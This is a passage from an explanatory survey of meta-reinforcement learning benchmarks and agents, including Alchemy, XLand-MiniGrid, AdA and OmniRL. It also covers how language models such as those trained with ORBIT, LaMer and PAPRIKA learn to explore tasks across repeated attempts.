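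Because Wang and colleagues wrote the program that generates the chemistries, they could build an ideal observer to compare agents with. It keeps an exact belief about which chemistries are still possible and searches for the best actions within the current episode. It doesn't plan across episodes, but one episode is usually enough to rule out most chemistries. They also wrote a rule that uses no knowledge of the chemistry. It dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, drops it into the cauldron and starts on another.

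| Player | Average total over a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, a transformer agent | 156.2 |
| V-MPO on a text-like version without 3D graphics | 155.4 |
| Random dipping | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, a recurrent agent | 140.2 |

Both agents were strong for their time and had trained for 20 billion steps on the 3D game, yet they did about as well as dipping stones into potions at random. The 3D world can't be the main reason, since V-MPO scored no higher on the simplified version, which lists the stones and potions and lets the agent choose a stone and a container directly.

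V-MPO gathered enough information but used it poorly. It dipped stones into so many potions that an ideal observer could have worked out the chemistry from the results. But it used no fewer potions in the tenth episode than in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer as the episodes went on. Wang and colleagues also compared V-MPO's choices with those of two artificial players, one that knew that potions come in opposite pairs and one that didn't. V-MPO's choices were closer to those of the player that didn't know this.

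In the simplified game, V-MPO's score rose almost to the ideal observer's when Wang and colleagues gave it the true chemistry as an extra input, and nearly as much when they gave it the ideal observer's belief. V-MPO also came close to the ideal observer without either input when it was also trained to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present. As with the slot machine whose payout identifies the best one, learning to predict helped the agent use what it saw.

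Alchemy tests whether an agent can draw conclusions from its experiments much more than whether it will give up reward to run them. The ideal observer scores only 4.1 points (about 1.4%) below the oracle, because it experiments on stones it would try to improve anyway. On the 5 by 5 grid, by contrast, the best possible agent earns about 16% less return than the oracle over four episodes.

### Rule discovery in XLand-MiniGrid

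Alchemy runs at only 30 frames per second, and DeepMind has not released XLand 2.0, the large simulated world in which its Adaptive Agents Team trained AdA. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a free gridworld with similar tasks that runs at millions of steps per second on a GPU. Each task has a goal and a set of rules, and the agent isn't told either. For example, the goal might be to put a red circle next to a green circle when the world starts without a red circle. The agent has to discover that putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns the two into a red circle.

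The agent sees only a small area in front of it. It gets a single reward, at the end of an episode in which it meets the goal (*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The objects move to new random positions at each reset, while the goal and rules stay the same.

To stop agents from succeeding by trying everything, Nikulin and colleagues limited the length of an episode so that an agent without memory would not have time to test every combination in each episode. They also added distractor rules that use up an object the agent needs. In their example, putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the task unsolvable until the next reset. An agent that makes this mistake loses the reward for one episode, but with 25 episodes in a lifetime it gains a lot by remembering the rule.

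The benchmark has four sets of tasks (trivial, small, medium and high), each with at least a million tasks. Tasks in the trivial set have a goal but no chain of rules to discover, while the hardest tasks have up to 18 rules. The baseline is RL² with a recurrent memory. Nikulin and colleagues report its total reward over 25 episodes on 4,096 test tasks. They recommend comparing agents by the 20th percentile, the score that an agent exceeds on 80% of tasks, because they argue that easy tasks dominate the average. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average score, but it may not have the highest 20th percentile.

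The baseline's scores were far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile. Even a trillion steps of training on the high set did not bring it close. When Nikulin and colleagues tested the agent on types of goal left out of training, it did much worse than on familiar types, even in the trivial set.

Exploration is only part of the difficulty. In another experiment, Nikulin and colleagues told the agent the goal and the rules, trained it on 65,536 tasks from the medium set, and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved simple tasks, but its 20th-percentile score was near zero. This agent had nothing left to discover, so it must have failed at planning or carrying out its plan. A low score on the standard version could have the same cause.

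### A checklist for judging a benchmark

The following checks apply to any benchmark that scores return during learning, including the text games and ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that researchers use to test language models.

#### 1. Compare a memoryless policy with an oracle

If a policy without memory earns nearly as much over a lifetime as an oracle, exploration can add little. In Procgen, for instance, policies with and without memory scored about the same.

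The memoryless policy needs the step number as an input. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) studied one fixed XLand-MiniGrid task, finding and picking up a red ball within 32 steps. An agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than a smaller one without. But the reward shrinks with every step and time is limited, so it helps to know how much time has passed, and a network with memory can count steps. When a memoryless network as large as the one with memory received the step number, the gap on new maps fell to 3.3 points. Without the step number, the extra size brought no measurable benefit. In a lifetime of several episodes, a memoryless policy should probably receive the episode number too.

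Random variation can also produce a gap. On the same task, Reveron-Fonseca found that detecting a true difference of 10 points in final success took about ten training runs per agent, with matching random seeds. Many comparisons in this field use three to five runs.

The oracle needs checking as well, because a trained oracle can fall well short of the best possible score. PEARL beat one on the running robots, and the XLand-MiniGrid agent that knew the rules scored poorly. If the oracle falls short, the gap will look smaller than it is.

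A large gap between a memoryless policy and an oracle means that the agent has something to find out, but it may be easy to find. In HalfCheetahDir, a memoryless policy does far worse than an oracle because it can't know which way to run, but an agent with memory can infer the direction from a single reward.

#### 2. Plot the reward for every episode, starting with the first

When identifying the task requires substantial exploration, even a very good agent starts below the oracle and then catches up, as on the 5 by 5 grid. If return per episode is high and flat from the first episode, as METTA's was on HalfCheetahVel, the agent needed almost no exploration to identify the task. If it is low and flat, the agent isn't using what happened in earlier episodes. V-MPO's steady use of potions in Alchemy suggests the same problem.

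A success rate measured after ten free episodes does not show how the agent's performance changed during those episodes. Neither does a single total for the lifetime, because an agent that starts well and never improves can get the same total as one that starts badly and learns. Reporting the number of steps alongside success, as Najar and colleagues did for PointMaze, shows how much time the agent wasted.

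#### 3. Test on new tasks, and check how new they are

An agent may do well on its training tasks and still be unable to explore a new one, like the agent that memorised 128 mazes. HalfCheetahDir can't test for this because it has only two tasks and the agent trains on both. ML1 tests the agent on new positions for a familiar job, ML10 and ML45 test it on new jobs, and Nikulin and colleagues' experiment with held-out goals tests it on new types of goal.

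Papers that report results on a benchmark don't always use its held-out tasks. Hwang and colleagues evaluated MATE on variations of ML10's ten training tasks and left out the five test tasks. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* did the same with ML45's 45 training tasks because the full benchmark was too difficult. These scores can't be compared with METTA's success rate on new kinds of task.

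## Does it work when the tasks are many and unfamiliar?

Meta-World's largest benchmark trains an agent on 45 kinds of task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) on a pool of 25 billion tasks and tested it on tasks outside the pool. The method is RL² at a much larger scale.

### What AdA has to find out

XLand 2.0 is a simulated 3D world of uneven terrain, cubes, spheres and pyramids, which the agent sees through a first-person camera. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward on every frame in which it meets the goal. The agent knows the goal but often doesn't know the production rules, which determine what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers can hide an entire rule, one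 of its objects, or the condition that triggers it. XLand 2.0 allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects. Another destroys the objects the agent needs, so it can't succeed until the next reset. Training tasks contain dead ends like this so that the agent doesn't learn to trigger every rule it can.

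An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 of the agent's steps, and a training lifetime has one to six episodes. Each reset restores the same layout and changes only the direction the agent faces, which makes the tasks easier in one way than those of XLand-MiniGrid. XLand-MiniGrid moves the objects at every reset and also hides the goal.

### How DeepMind trained it

AdA learns from the discounted reward of every episode in a lifetime, so early mistakes count in training. Its memory is a transformer that covers about 1,800 steps, or six of the longest episodes.

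Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy for AdA to learn anything from. The Adaptive Agents Team therefore trained it only on an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which it seemed to have the most left to learn. They estimated how much AdA had left to learn by measuring how wrong its predictions of future reward were. They used only the errors from the last episode of a lifetime, which worked better than using the first episode or the average. They suggest that large errors in early episodes often come from exploration rather than a bad policy.

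For its first four billion steps, AdA learned partly by matching the choices of a smaller agent that had already trained on the same kind of tasks. The single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. Training both agents took about five weeks in total on 64 of Google's AI chips, and AdA was still improving at the end.

### More attempts, better scores

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks with lifetimes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 episodes. To estimate how close each score was to the best possible, it divided the score by that of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA did better with more episodes on over 80% of the tasks. The second episode helped most, but scores kept rising up to 13 episodes, more than twice the longest lifetime in training.

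With a single episode, AdA only matched a baseline agent trained on single-episode lifetimes, so a one-episode test would not have shown what AdA gained from training on longer lifetimes. DeepMind's earlier XLand agents, from 2021, trained in a version of the world without production rules, and their developers focused on zero-shot performance in new games.

DeepMind trained AdA on the return from every episode (K=0 in Beck and colleagues' notation), but each of these scores counts only the last episode (K=H−1), so they don't measure return during learning. Reporting scores for every lifetime length partly makes up for the uncounted early episodes, since slow learning lowers the scores in the shorter lifetimes.

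#### The comparison with people

The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and recruited 100 people to play them. Each person practised on 23 other tasks, then played all 30, with a lifetime of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 episodes on each. Nobody played the same task with two different lifetime lengths, because people can't erase their memory of a task. This gave about 19 human results for each combination of task and length.

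The median score rose with the number of episodes for both AdA and the human players. On most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few episodes. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also compared the two after dividing each set of scores by its own maximum. The evidence that AdA improves in about as few attempts as people do is therefore stronger than the evidence about which of them plays better.

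### What the result depended on

The team changed one factor at a time, mostly with a single training run per setting. The median score had varied little across five runs of a smaller AdA, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04.

| Change | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Replace the transformer with a plain recurrent network of the same size | Almost no improvement over a lifetime |
| Add attention over past steps to the recurrent network | Recovers most of the transformer's performance |
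| Draw training tasks at random, with no curriculum | Much lower scores, in the first episode and later ones |
| Train a large model (265 million transformer parameters) without a teacher | Worse than a model with 23 million |
| Lengthen the memory from 600 steps to 4,200 | Higher scores, mostly in longer lifetimes |
| Enlarge the task pool from 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, mostly on the hardest tasks |

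Larger models also scored higher, and the benefit grew with the number of episodes, but they took more computation to run. When the team gave every model the same total computation, the best had about 57 million transformer parameters. The largest completed only 5 billion training steps, compared with 97 billion for the smallest.

The variety of tasks seems to matter as well as their number. The team compared 4,000 landscapes with one empty room that had 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. In the varied landscapes, models kept improving up to the largest size tested, 75 million transformer parameters, while in the empty room performance fell beyond 42 million. The two groups had different teachers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to variety.

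AdA also stopped improving after about 13 episodes, a limit that came from its training. A smaller version trained on lifetimes of up to 24 episodes, with a memory four times as long, kept improving for more than 30 minutes of play.

### Tasks it couldn't do

In the Spacer Tool task, the agent has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them together with a third object. People solved this and AdA didn't. The team thinks this is because situations that call for a tool are extremely rare in XLand. In another task, AdA did better than people at combining eight objects on a small plateau without knocking any off the edge.

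AdA failed on Spacer Tool even after a human expert played the first episode while it watched through the same camera, so exploration was not its only problem there. Demonstrations did help on many other tasks, although AdA had never trained with any. When the solution needed one or two rules, AdA usually triggered them straight away after a demonstration. When it needed three or more, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. An agent like this can fail because it never finds a fact it needs, forgets it, or never learned the skill to use it.

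Training had also given AdA a bias. Two tasks had identical landscapes, but the goal was a yellow cube on the right in one and a black cube on the left in the other. In short lifetimes, AdA did worse on the yellow-cube task because it tended to go to the black cube in its early episodes. A demonstration fixed this. The habit may have come from a preference for black cubes or for things on its left.

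### Did AdA have to give up reward to explore?

AdA receives the number of episodes remaining as an input, so it could explore more when it has longer to benefit. The team tested whether it does by comparing its first-episode scores in lifetimes of one episode and of eight, and the scores were almost identical. In the example with the two unlabelled jars, by contrast, the best first action changes from the plain dinner to a jar once the robot has eight dinners to cook.

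One possible reason is that exploring in XLand tasks rarely means giving up reward. In one of the hand-written tasks, holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per episode. The best first move is to pick any sphere, whether there is one episode or ten. An agent that rules out spheres that failed and repeats the one that works succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third. It never gives up reward to learn, because until it finds the right sphere, an untried one is both the most likely to work and the most informative choice.

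The other possibility is that AdA should have explored more and didn't learn to. The Adaptive Agents Team accepts that the training may have discouraged exploration, since AdA learned from the reward of all its episodes, with a discount that favours early episodes. Either way, AdA is strong evidence that an agent can learn hidden rules by experiment and remember them, but weak evidence that it can give up reward for information that helps only later. The main difficulty that First-Explore and HyperX address, learning to explore when exploring loses reward, may hardly arise in XLand.

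### When the prior misleads

AdA's 1,000 test tasks were new, but they came from the same generator as its training tasks. A prior that helps on familiar tasks can hurt performance on others. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that learns to search for a hidden target. It explores well when the target is inside its training region, but its exploration fails "catastrophically" when the region is slightly larger.

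To analyse this, they use a simple kind of agent that makes one random guess per episode until it finds the target, then goes back to it every time. If the agent guesses location g with probability d(g), it needs 1/d(g) episodes on average to find a target there. The best exploration policy for a training distribution p minimises

$$\sum_g \frac{p(g)}{d(g)},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d(g)\propto\sqrt{p(g)}.$$

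Suppose that in the kitchen with twenty places to look, the pot is in one of the four usual cabinets in 99% of training homes and in one of the other sixteen places in 1%. The table compares the best policy for that training mix with the best policy for homes where the pot is outside those four cabinets half the time.

| Average evenings needed to find the pot | Trained with 1% unusual homes | Trained with 50% unusual homes |
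|---|---|---|
| Pot in a usual cabinet | 4.8 | 12 |
| Pot somewhere else | 96 | 24 |
| Average when 1% of homes are unusual | 5.7 | 12.1 |
| Average when 50% of homes are unusual | 50 | 18 |

A robot trained only on ordinary homes would never look outside the cabinets, so in an unusual home it would search forever. A robot trained on a wider range of homes avoids this, but takes about twice as long in ordinary homes.

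#### Training for several sizes of shift

Since nobody knows in advance how unfamiliar the test tasks will be, Ajay and colleagues train several agents. Each one maximises its return on the worst task distribution q within some distance ε of the training distribution:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{q:\,D(p_{\text{train}}\|q)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim q}\big[\text{average return per episode}\big]$$

DiAMetR trains several agents, each with a different ε, which sets how far an adversary can shift the training towards tasks on which the agent does badly. The adversary has no effect at ε=0, which leaves ordinary meta-training on return during learning. At larger ε, the adversary also uses a learned model to invent tasks outside the training set, such as targets further away. At test time, DiAMetR treats the choice of agent as a bandit problem and uses Thompson sampling to find the one that does best.

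In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to find a hidden target and received a reward only when it was close. Each lifetime had two episodes of 200 steps. The target was at most 0.5 units from the start in training but up to 0.7 units away in testing, which roughly doubles the area to search. Ajay and colleagues also tested a wind-blown robot, a gripper looking for an object and an arm pushing a block.

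DiAMetR matched or beat RL², VariBAD and HyperX in all four environments. Every method got worse as the targets moved further out, but DiAMetR got worse more slowly, so its lead grew with the size of the shift. Always using the agent with the broadest training did badly when the shift was small, as in the kitchen.

DiAMetR used 250 lifetimes on the shifted tasks to choose its agent. The comparison was fair because the other methods fine-tuned on the same number. For the four-legged robot, though, 250 lifetimes is 100,000 steps. A total that counts reward from the first step would have to include those steps, and choosing an agent this way would increase that total only over many tasks from the new distribution.

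### Is plain pretraining just as good?

A simpler approach is to train one policy on all the training tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, then fine-tune it on each new task. Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared this with the meta-reinforcement learning methods RL², PEARL and Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML). They argue that the field had mostly tested agents on variations of the training tasks, such as running at a different speed, and that fine-tuning might do better on tasks unlike those in training.

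| | Coinrun (a Procgen game) | RLBench (robot arm) | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 10 jobs | Up to 10 games |
| Test tasks | 20 new levels | 5 jobs, each left out of training in turn | 5 new games |
| Meta-learning methods | Reptile, RL² | Reptile, PEARL | Reptile, PEARL |
| Result | Fine-tuning was best, and RL² didn't improve during the test | Fine-tuning matched Reptile, and PEARL didn't adapt | Mixed, with training from scratch competitive |

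On Coinrun, each agent had 2 million steps on every new level. Fine-tuning learned faster than the alternatives and performed better at the end. RL², which adapted only through its memory, did not improve. On RLBench, PEARL initially performed as well as the others but did not improve, so its ability came from its earlier training rather than from experience with the new task.

These results undercut the idea that meta-training teaches a general ability to learn, but the comparison tests whether skills carry over to new tasks much more than whether agents explore well. Zhao and colleagues assume that an agent can tell from one observation which task it is in, as it can with a new Atari game. The agent then has nothing like the hidden pot to find, and it doesn't need memory to identify the task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PEARL failed because its training tasks looked so different from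 each other that it never needed to learn from its context.

2 million steps is over 500 times as long as AdA's longest lifetimes, which last 3,900 steps (13 episodes of 300 steps). Fine-tuning suits an agent that has a long time on a task it can already recognise. In the kitchen with four cabinets, a pretrained policy without memory would open cabinets at random on the first evening, and gradient updates would take many dinners to teach it where the pot was.

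Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xiong, Zintgraf, Beck and others, which found that fine-tuning memory-based agents with gradient updates at test time helps them on tasks outside their training distribution.

### Training on random worlds

AdA's worlds all share the same physics and kinds of object. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, removed almost all such shared structure with AnyMDP, a collection of abstract MDPs whose transitions and rewards are generated at random. The states in each task form a rough line, moves reach only nearby states, and the valuable states lie at the far end. The chance of getting there by random play shrinks exponentially with the length of the line, so an agent has to explore systematically.

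The agent, OmniRL, learned from 512,000 recorded lifetimes of 12,000 steps each, about 6 billion steps, produced by policies of varying quality. It learned to predict the action an oracle would have taken at each step, which is ordinary supervised learning and takes much less compute than reinforcement learning.

The table compares OmniRL with two standard algorithms that learned each task from scratch. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the oracle is 100%. The episode column gives the number of episodes each learner took to come within 1% of its own best score. OmniRL never trained on the tasks in the last three rows.

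| Task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random worlds, 16 states | 92.0% (4,700 episodes) | 90.6% (9,700) | 95.3% (29) |
| Random worlds, 128 states | 73.2% (6,900) | 49.0% (8,600) | 80.2% (100) |
| Dark room, 10 by 10 cells | 89.0% (1,700) | 92.3% (570) | 91.7% (100) |
| Slippery frozen lake | 96.0% (10,000) | 95.6% (4,700) | 79.5% (245) |
| Slot machines, 5 arms | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) | 82.5% (103) |

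OmniRL usually learned far faster than the standard algorithms, including on games it had not been trained on, though it sometimes finished well below them. Wang and colleagues also had to reshape the rewards and divide continuous problems, such as balancing a pendulum, into discrete states. *ICR-RL* (2025) criticises the restriction to discrete tasks and the heavy pretraining, and builds a learner from a general-purpose regression model that was never trained on reinforcement learning data.

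The training target has a drawback that the scores don't show. An oracle already knows the task, so it never acts just to gain information. A network that imitates it perfectly will choose each action with the probability that the oracle would choose it, so it would never act just to gain information either, just as the posterior-sampling robot would never read the note on the fridge.

#### How many tasks are enough?

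Wang and colleagues also trained the model on 128,000 recordings drawn from different numbers of worlds. They measured how much its error in predicting the oracle's action fell as it gained experience in a world.

| Worlds in training | Fall in error, training worlds | Fall in error, new worlds | Steps to an 80% fall, new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | never |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | never |
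| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

With 100 worlds, the model memorised them and learned to recognise which one it was in. It took only 880 steps to reach an 80% fall on the training worlds, but this approach was almost useless on new worlds. With 128,000 worlds, memorising was no longer practical, and the model learned a more general way of learning, which took 5,200 steps to reach the same fall. With 10,000 worlds or fewer, training for too long made the model worse on new worlds even as it kept improving on the training worlds.

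Wang and colleagues conclude that making a learner more general makes it adapt more slowly. They therefore argue that researchers should judge a learner by its performance at the end of a long lifetime, because a score over a short one can favour an agent that only recognises familiar tasks.

Their results show that early reward on familiar tasks is a poor measure of generality, but more because the tasks are familiar than because early reward is counted. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 worlds do badly on new worlds whichever way we score them. The choice of score matters more when comparing the models trained on the two largest sets. These end up almost equal on new worlds, but the one trained on 10,000 worlds reaches an 80% fall 1,200 steps sooner, and a score taken only at the end of the lifetime would not reflect that advantage. Someone who expects unfamiliar tasks can test on unfamiliar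 tasks and still count reward from the first step.

Results in random worlds don't yet show that one agent can learn across very different settings. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on several domains at once. They call this a first step and consider scaling beyond toy tasks and single domains an open challenge.

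## Can language models learn a new task by exploring it?

Most of the agents described so far began training with random weights, so all they learned came from their training tasks. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes descriptions of kitchens, shops and board games. This gives it prior knowledge that nobody chose to match its later tasks.

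The test stays the same. The model attempts one task several times with fixed weights and uses the transcript of its earlier attempts as memory.

Suppose a language model controls the robot chef and, based on the text it has read, gives the cabinet next to the stove a 70% chance of holding the pot and the other three cabinets 10% each. If households keep their pots this way, the robot opens 1.6 cabinets on average on the first evening and earns 44.4 points over five dinners. A robot with no preference earns 43.5. In homes where the pot is never next to the stove, the language model's robot opens three cabinets on average and earns 43. The wrong guess loses only half a point compared with having no preference, because one look inside a cabinet corrects it.

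### Slot machines in a prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in text. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The researchers varied the prompt in up to 32 ways, such as adding a hint to explore or asking the model to reason before answering.

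With only 10 or 20 runs per setup, total reward was too noisy to separate good strategies from bad ones, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted two kinds of failure instead. In a suffix failure, the model never picks the best button again after some point in the run. In the other, it keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often without settling on the better ones. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs in a 500-round experiment. It behaved much like a greedy rule that always picks the button with the best average so far.

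In the only set-up that worked well, GPT-4 got the hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. It failed when it got the raw list of results instead. The researchers' code was therefore doing part of the learning, since those counts and averages are all that an optimal player needs to remember about a slot machine. In a more complicated task, it may not be clear what such a summary should contain.

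### Newer models and misleading labels

Newer models do better on simple bandits, but what they know about words can hurt their performance. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options that averaged 75, 50 and 25 points. They changed only the names of the options, using either meaningless strings such as "f4tjo5" or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". These labels were either in the right order or had the top and bottom swapped.

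The table shows regret for the noise-free version, where trying each option once reveals all the payouts. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, 1 means always choosing the worst, and random choice averages 0.5. UCB1, the standard bandit algorithm, scores 0.15.

| Model | Meaningless labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
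| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

With meaningless labels, two of the three models matched or nearly matched UCB1. With correct labels, Qwen3 had no regret because it chose the best option from the start and never explored. With swapped labels, Qwen3 and OLMo did much worse than random choice because they kept choosing the option called "Highest", which gave the lowest reward. They would have discovered this by trying the other two options.

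The models explored much more, and the labels influenced them less, when the payouts were −25, −50 and −75. Subtracting 100 from every payout doesn't change which option is best or by how much. Austin and colleagues think the models expect rewards to fall within a certain range because of how people usually write about rewards, and so treat any positive number as good enough.

#### Choosing what to look at

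A model can also fail because it draws the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two problems with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with certain buttons blocked in some rounds, and then has to name the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the game tests information gathering, not return during learning.

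The best possible player names the right button in 67.8% of games. Forty-six people who played 100 games each managed about 61%, and the best models did about as well. To find out why players fell short, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have found the answer from each player's button presses. The gap between 67.8% and the perfect reasoner's score is due to poor choices of what to press, and the gap between the perfect reasoner's score and the player's own is due to poor conclusions.

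Letting the models reason at length reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose buttons less well, and that difference was statistically significant in all but one case. The models tested include GPT-5 but are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may have closed the gap.

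### ORBIT: training across three attempts

Lin and colleagues used a method called ORBIT to train language models to explore. ORBIT is RL² with a pretrained language model in place of the small recurrent network. They trained open Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the model has to work out its opponent's habits. Each game had 512 variants, such as versions with different secret words.

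A training lifetime works like this:

1. The model plays three episodes of the same variant, with the full transcript in its context.
2. Its reward is the number of episodes it wins, from 0 to 3. The games' own points don't count, because a game with larger scores would otherwise dominate the training.
3. The model plays four such lifetimes on each variant, and training compares each one's reward with the average of the four.

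If the four lifetimes have 0, 1, 1 and 2 wins, the average is 1. Training makes every action in the last lifetime more likely, including those in a lost episode, and every action in the first lifetime less likely. Actions in a lost episode can therefore be reinforced if they led to wins later. Lin and colleagues left out extra memory systems and prompts telling the model to reflect, so that any gain would come from training across episodes.

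The tests used two games that were not in training. In Maze, the model sees only the squares next to it and has nine steps per episode to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per episode to find a hidden sequence, and the feedback from each guess helps with the next. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model won the third episode.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
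| None beyond the original Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Same games, rewarded for single episodes | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Ordinary training on single episodes produced most of the gain in Maze. In Mastermind it made the model slightly worse, and only training across episodes improved it. ORBIT's success rate rose from each episode to the next in both games, while the single-episode model's rate soon levelled off or fell.

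#### What the model did after failing

Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the model visited after a failure. In the second episode, after one loss, the original model reached an average of 1.64 new states, the model trained on single episodes 4.11, and ORBIT 4.69. In the third, after two losses, the averages were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. ORBIT explored only about 15% more than the model trained on single episodes, and the comparison is imperfect because each model failed on a different set of tasks.

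The behaviour is clearer in one transcript, where the model failed twice to solve a maze. Without being told to review its mistakes, it then listed the routes it had taken, noted that they had led to a dead end and a loop, and tried a different turn, which led to the goal.

#### Bigger models and the first attempt

Larger models gained most in the third episode, less in the second and least in the first, where the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information. Another possible explanation is that they compared the version of each model with the best third-episode score, which favours versions that do well late even if they start badly.

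Third-episode scores don't measure return during learning because they leave out the first two attempts. ORBIT's training reward counts all three episodes equally, so it matches return during learning more closely than the headline results do.

### LaMer: reflecting between attempts

LaMer, by Jiang and colleagues, also trains across episodes, but the model writes a short reflection after each failed attempt, and training rewards reflections that lead to success in the next attempt. The lifetime ends at the first success or after three attempts. In their main experiments, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by LaMer and by the strongest method they tested that trains on single episodes.

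| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Single-episode training | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Single-episode training | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (finding a product online) | Single-episode training | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

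On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than single-episode training on the first attempt but much better by the second. If a success is worth 1 point, multiplied by LaMer's default discount of 0.6 for each extra attempt, LaMer averages about 0.60 points on Minesweeper and single-episode training 0.54. On Webshop the averages are 0.79 and 0.74. LaMer scores higher even when early success counts for more, but single-episode training is better on these two tasks if only the first attempt can be used.

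The benefit is different in Sokoban, where the model can see the whole board and so has no hidden facts to discover. The gain must come from not repeating a plan that failed.

Written reflections worked better as memory than transcripts of the attempts. On Minesweeper, the model solved 69.5% of tasks within three attempts when it kept only the transcripts, 74.4% when it kept both, and 80.5% when it kept only the reflections. The transcripts may have distracted it from the reflections, which are shorter and more focused. Because the attempts have to run one after another, training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of episodes.

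Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After training on four kinds of chore, it succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. At placing two objects, it succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%. These chores were new but similar to the training chores, so this is an easier test than moving from Wordle to a maze.

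### PAPRIKA: learning to ask good questions

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents PAPRIKA, a method for teaching language models to explore within a single episode. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ten kinds of text task, including twenty questions, Battleship and a murder mystery. For most tasks, the model generated 20 attempts, and the researchers trained it to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over one that failed or took much longer. Needless questions therefore counted against the model, as they do when it is scored on return during learning.

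To test whether the skill carried over to new tasks, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model with one kind of task left out at a time. On an unseen bandit task, in which the model has 20 pulls to find the best machine, its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. It barely improved on unseen Mastermind. PAPRIKA's 2% success rate on Mastermind, which Lin and colleagues cite as a weakness, isn't comparable with ORBIT's score, because PAPRIKA's model had 12 guesses in one episode and ORBIT's had three guesses in each of three episodes.

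| | ORBIT | LaMer | PAPRIKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Wins across three episodes | Early success within three attempts | Success in few turns in one episode |
| What carries over between episodes | Full transcript | Transcript and written reflections | Nothing |
| Test on new tasks | Two new games | Two new kinds of chore | Each kind of task left out in turn |

### Games without instructions

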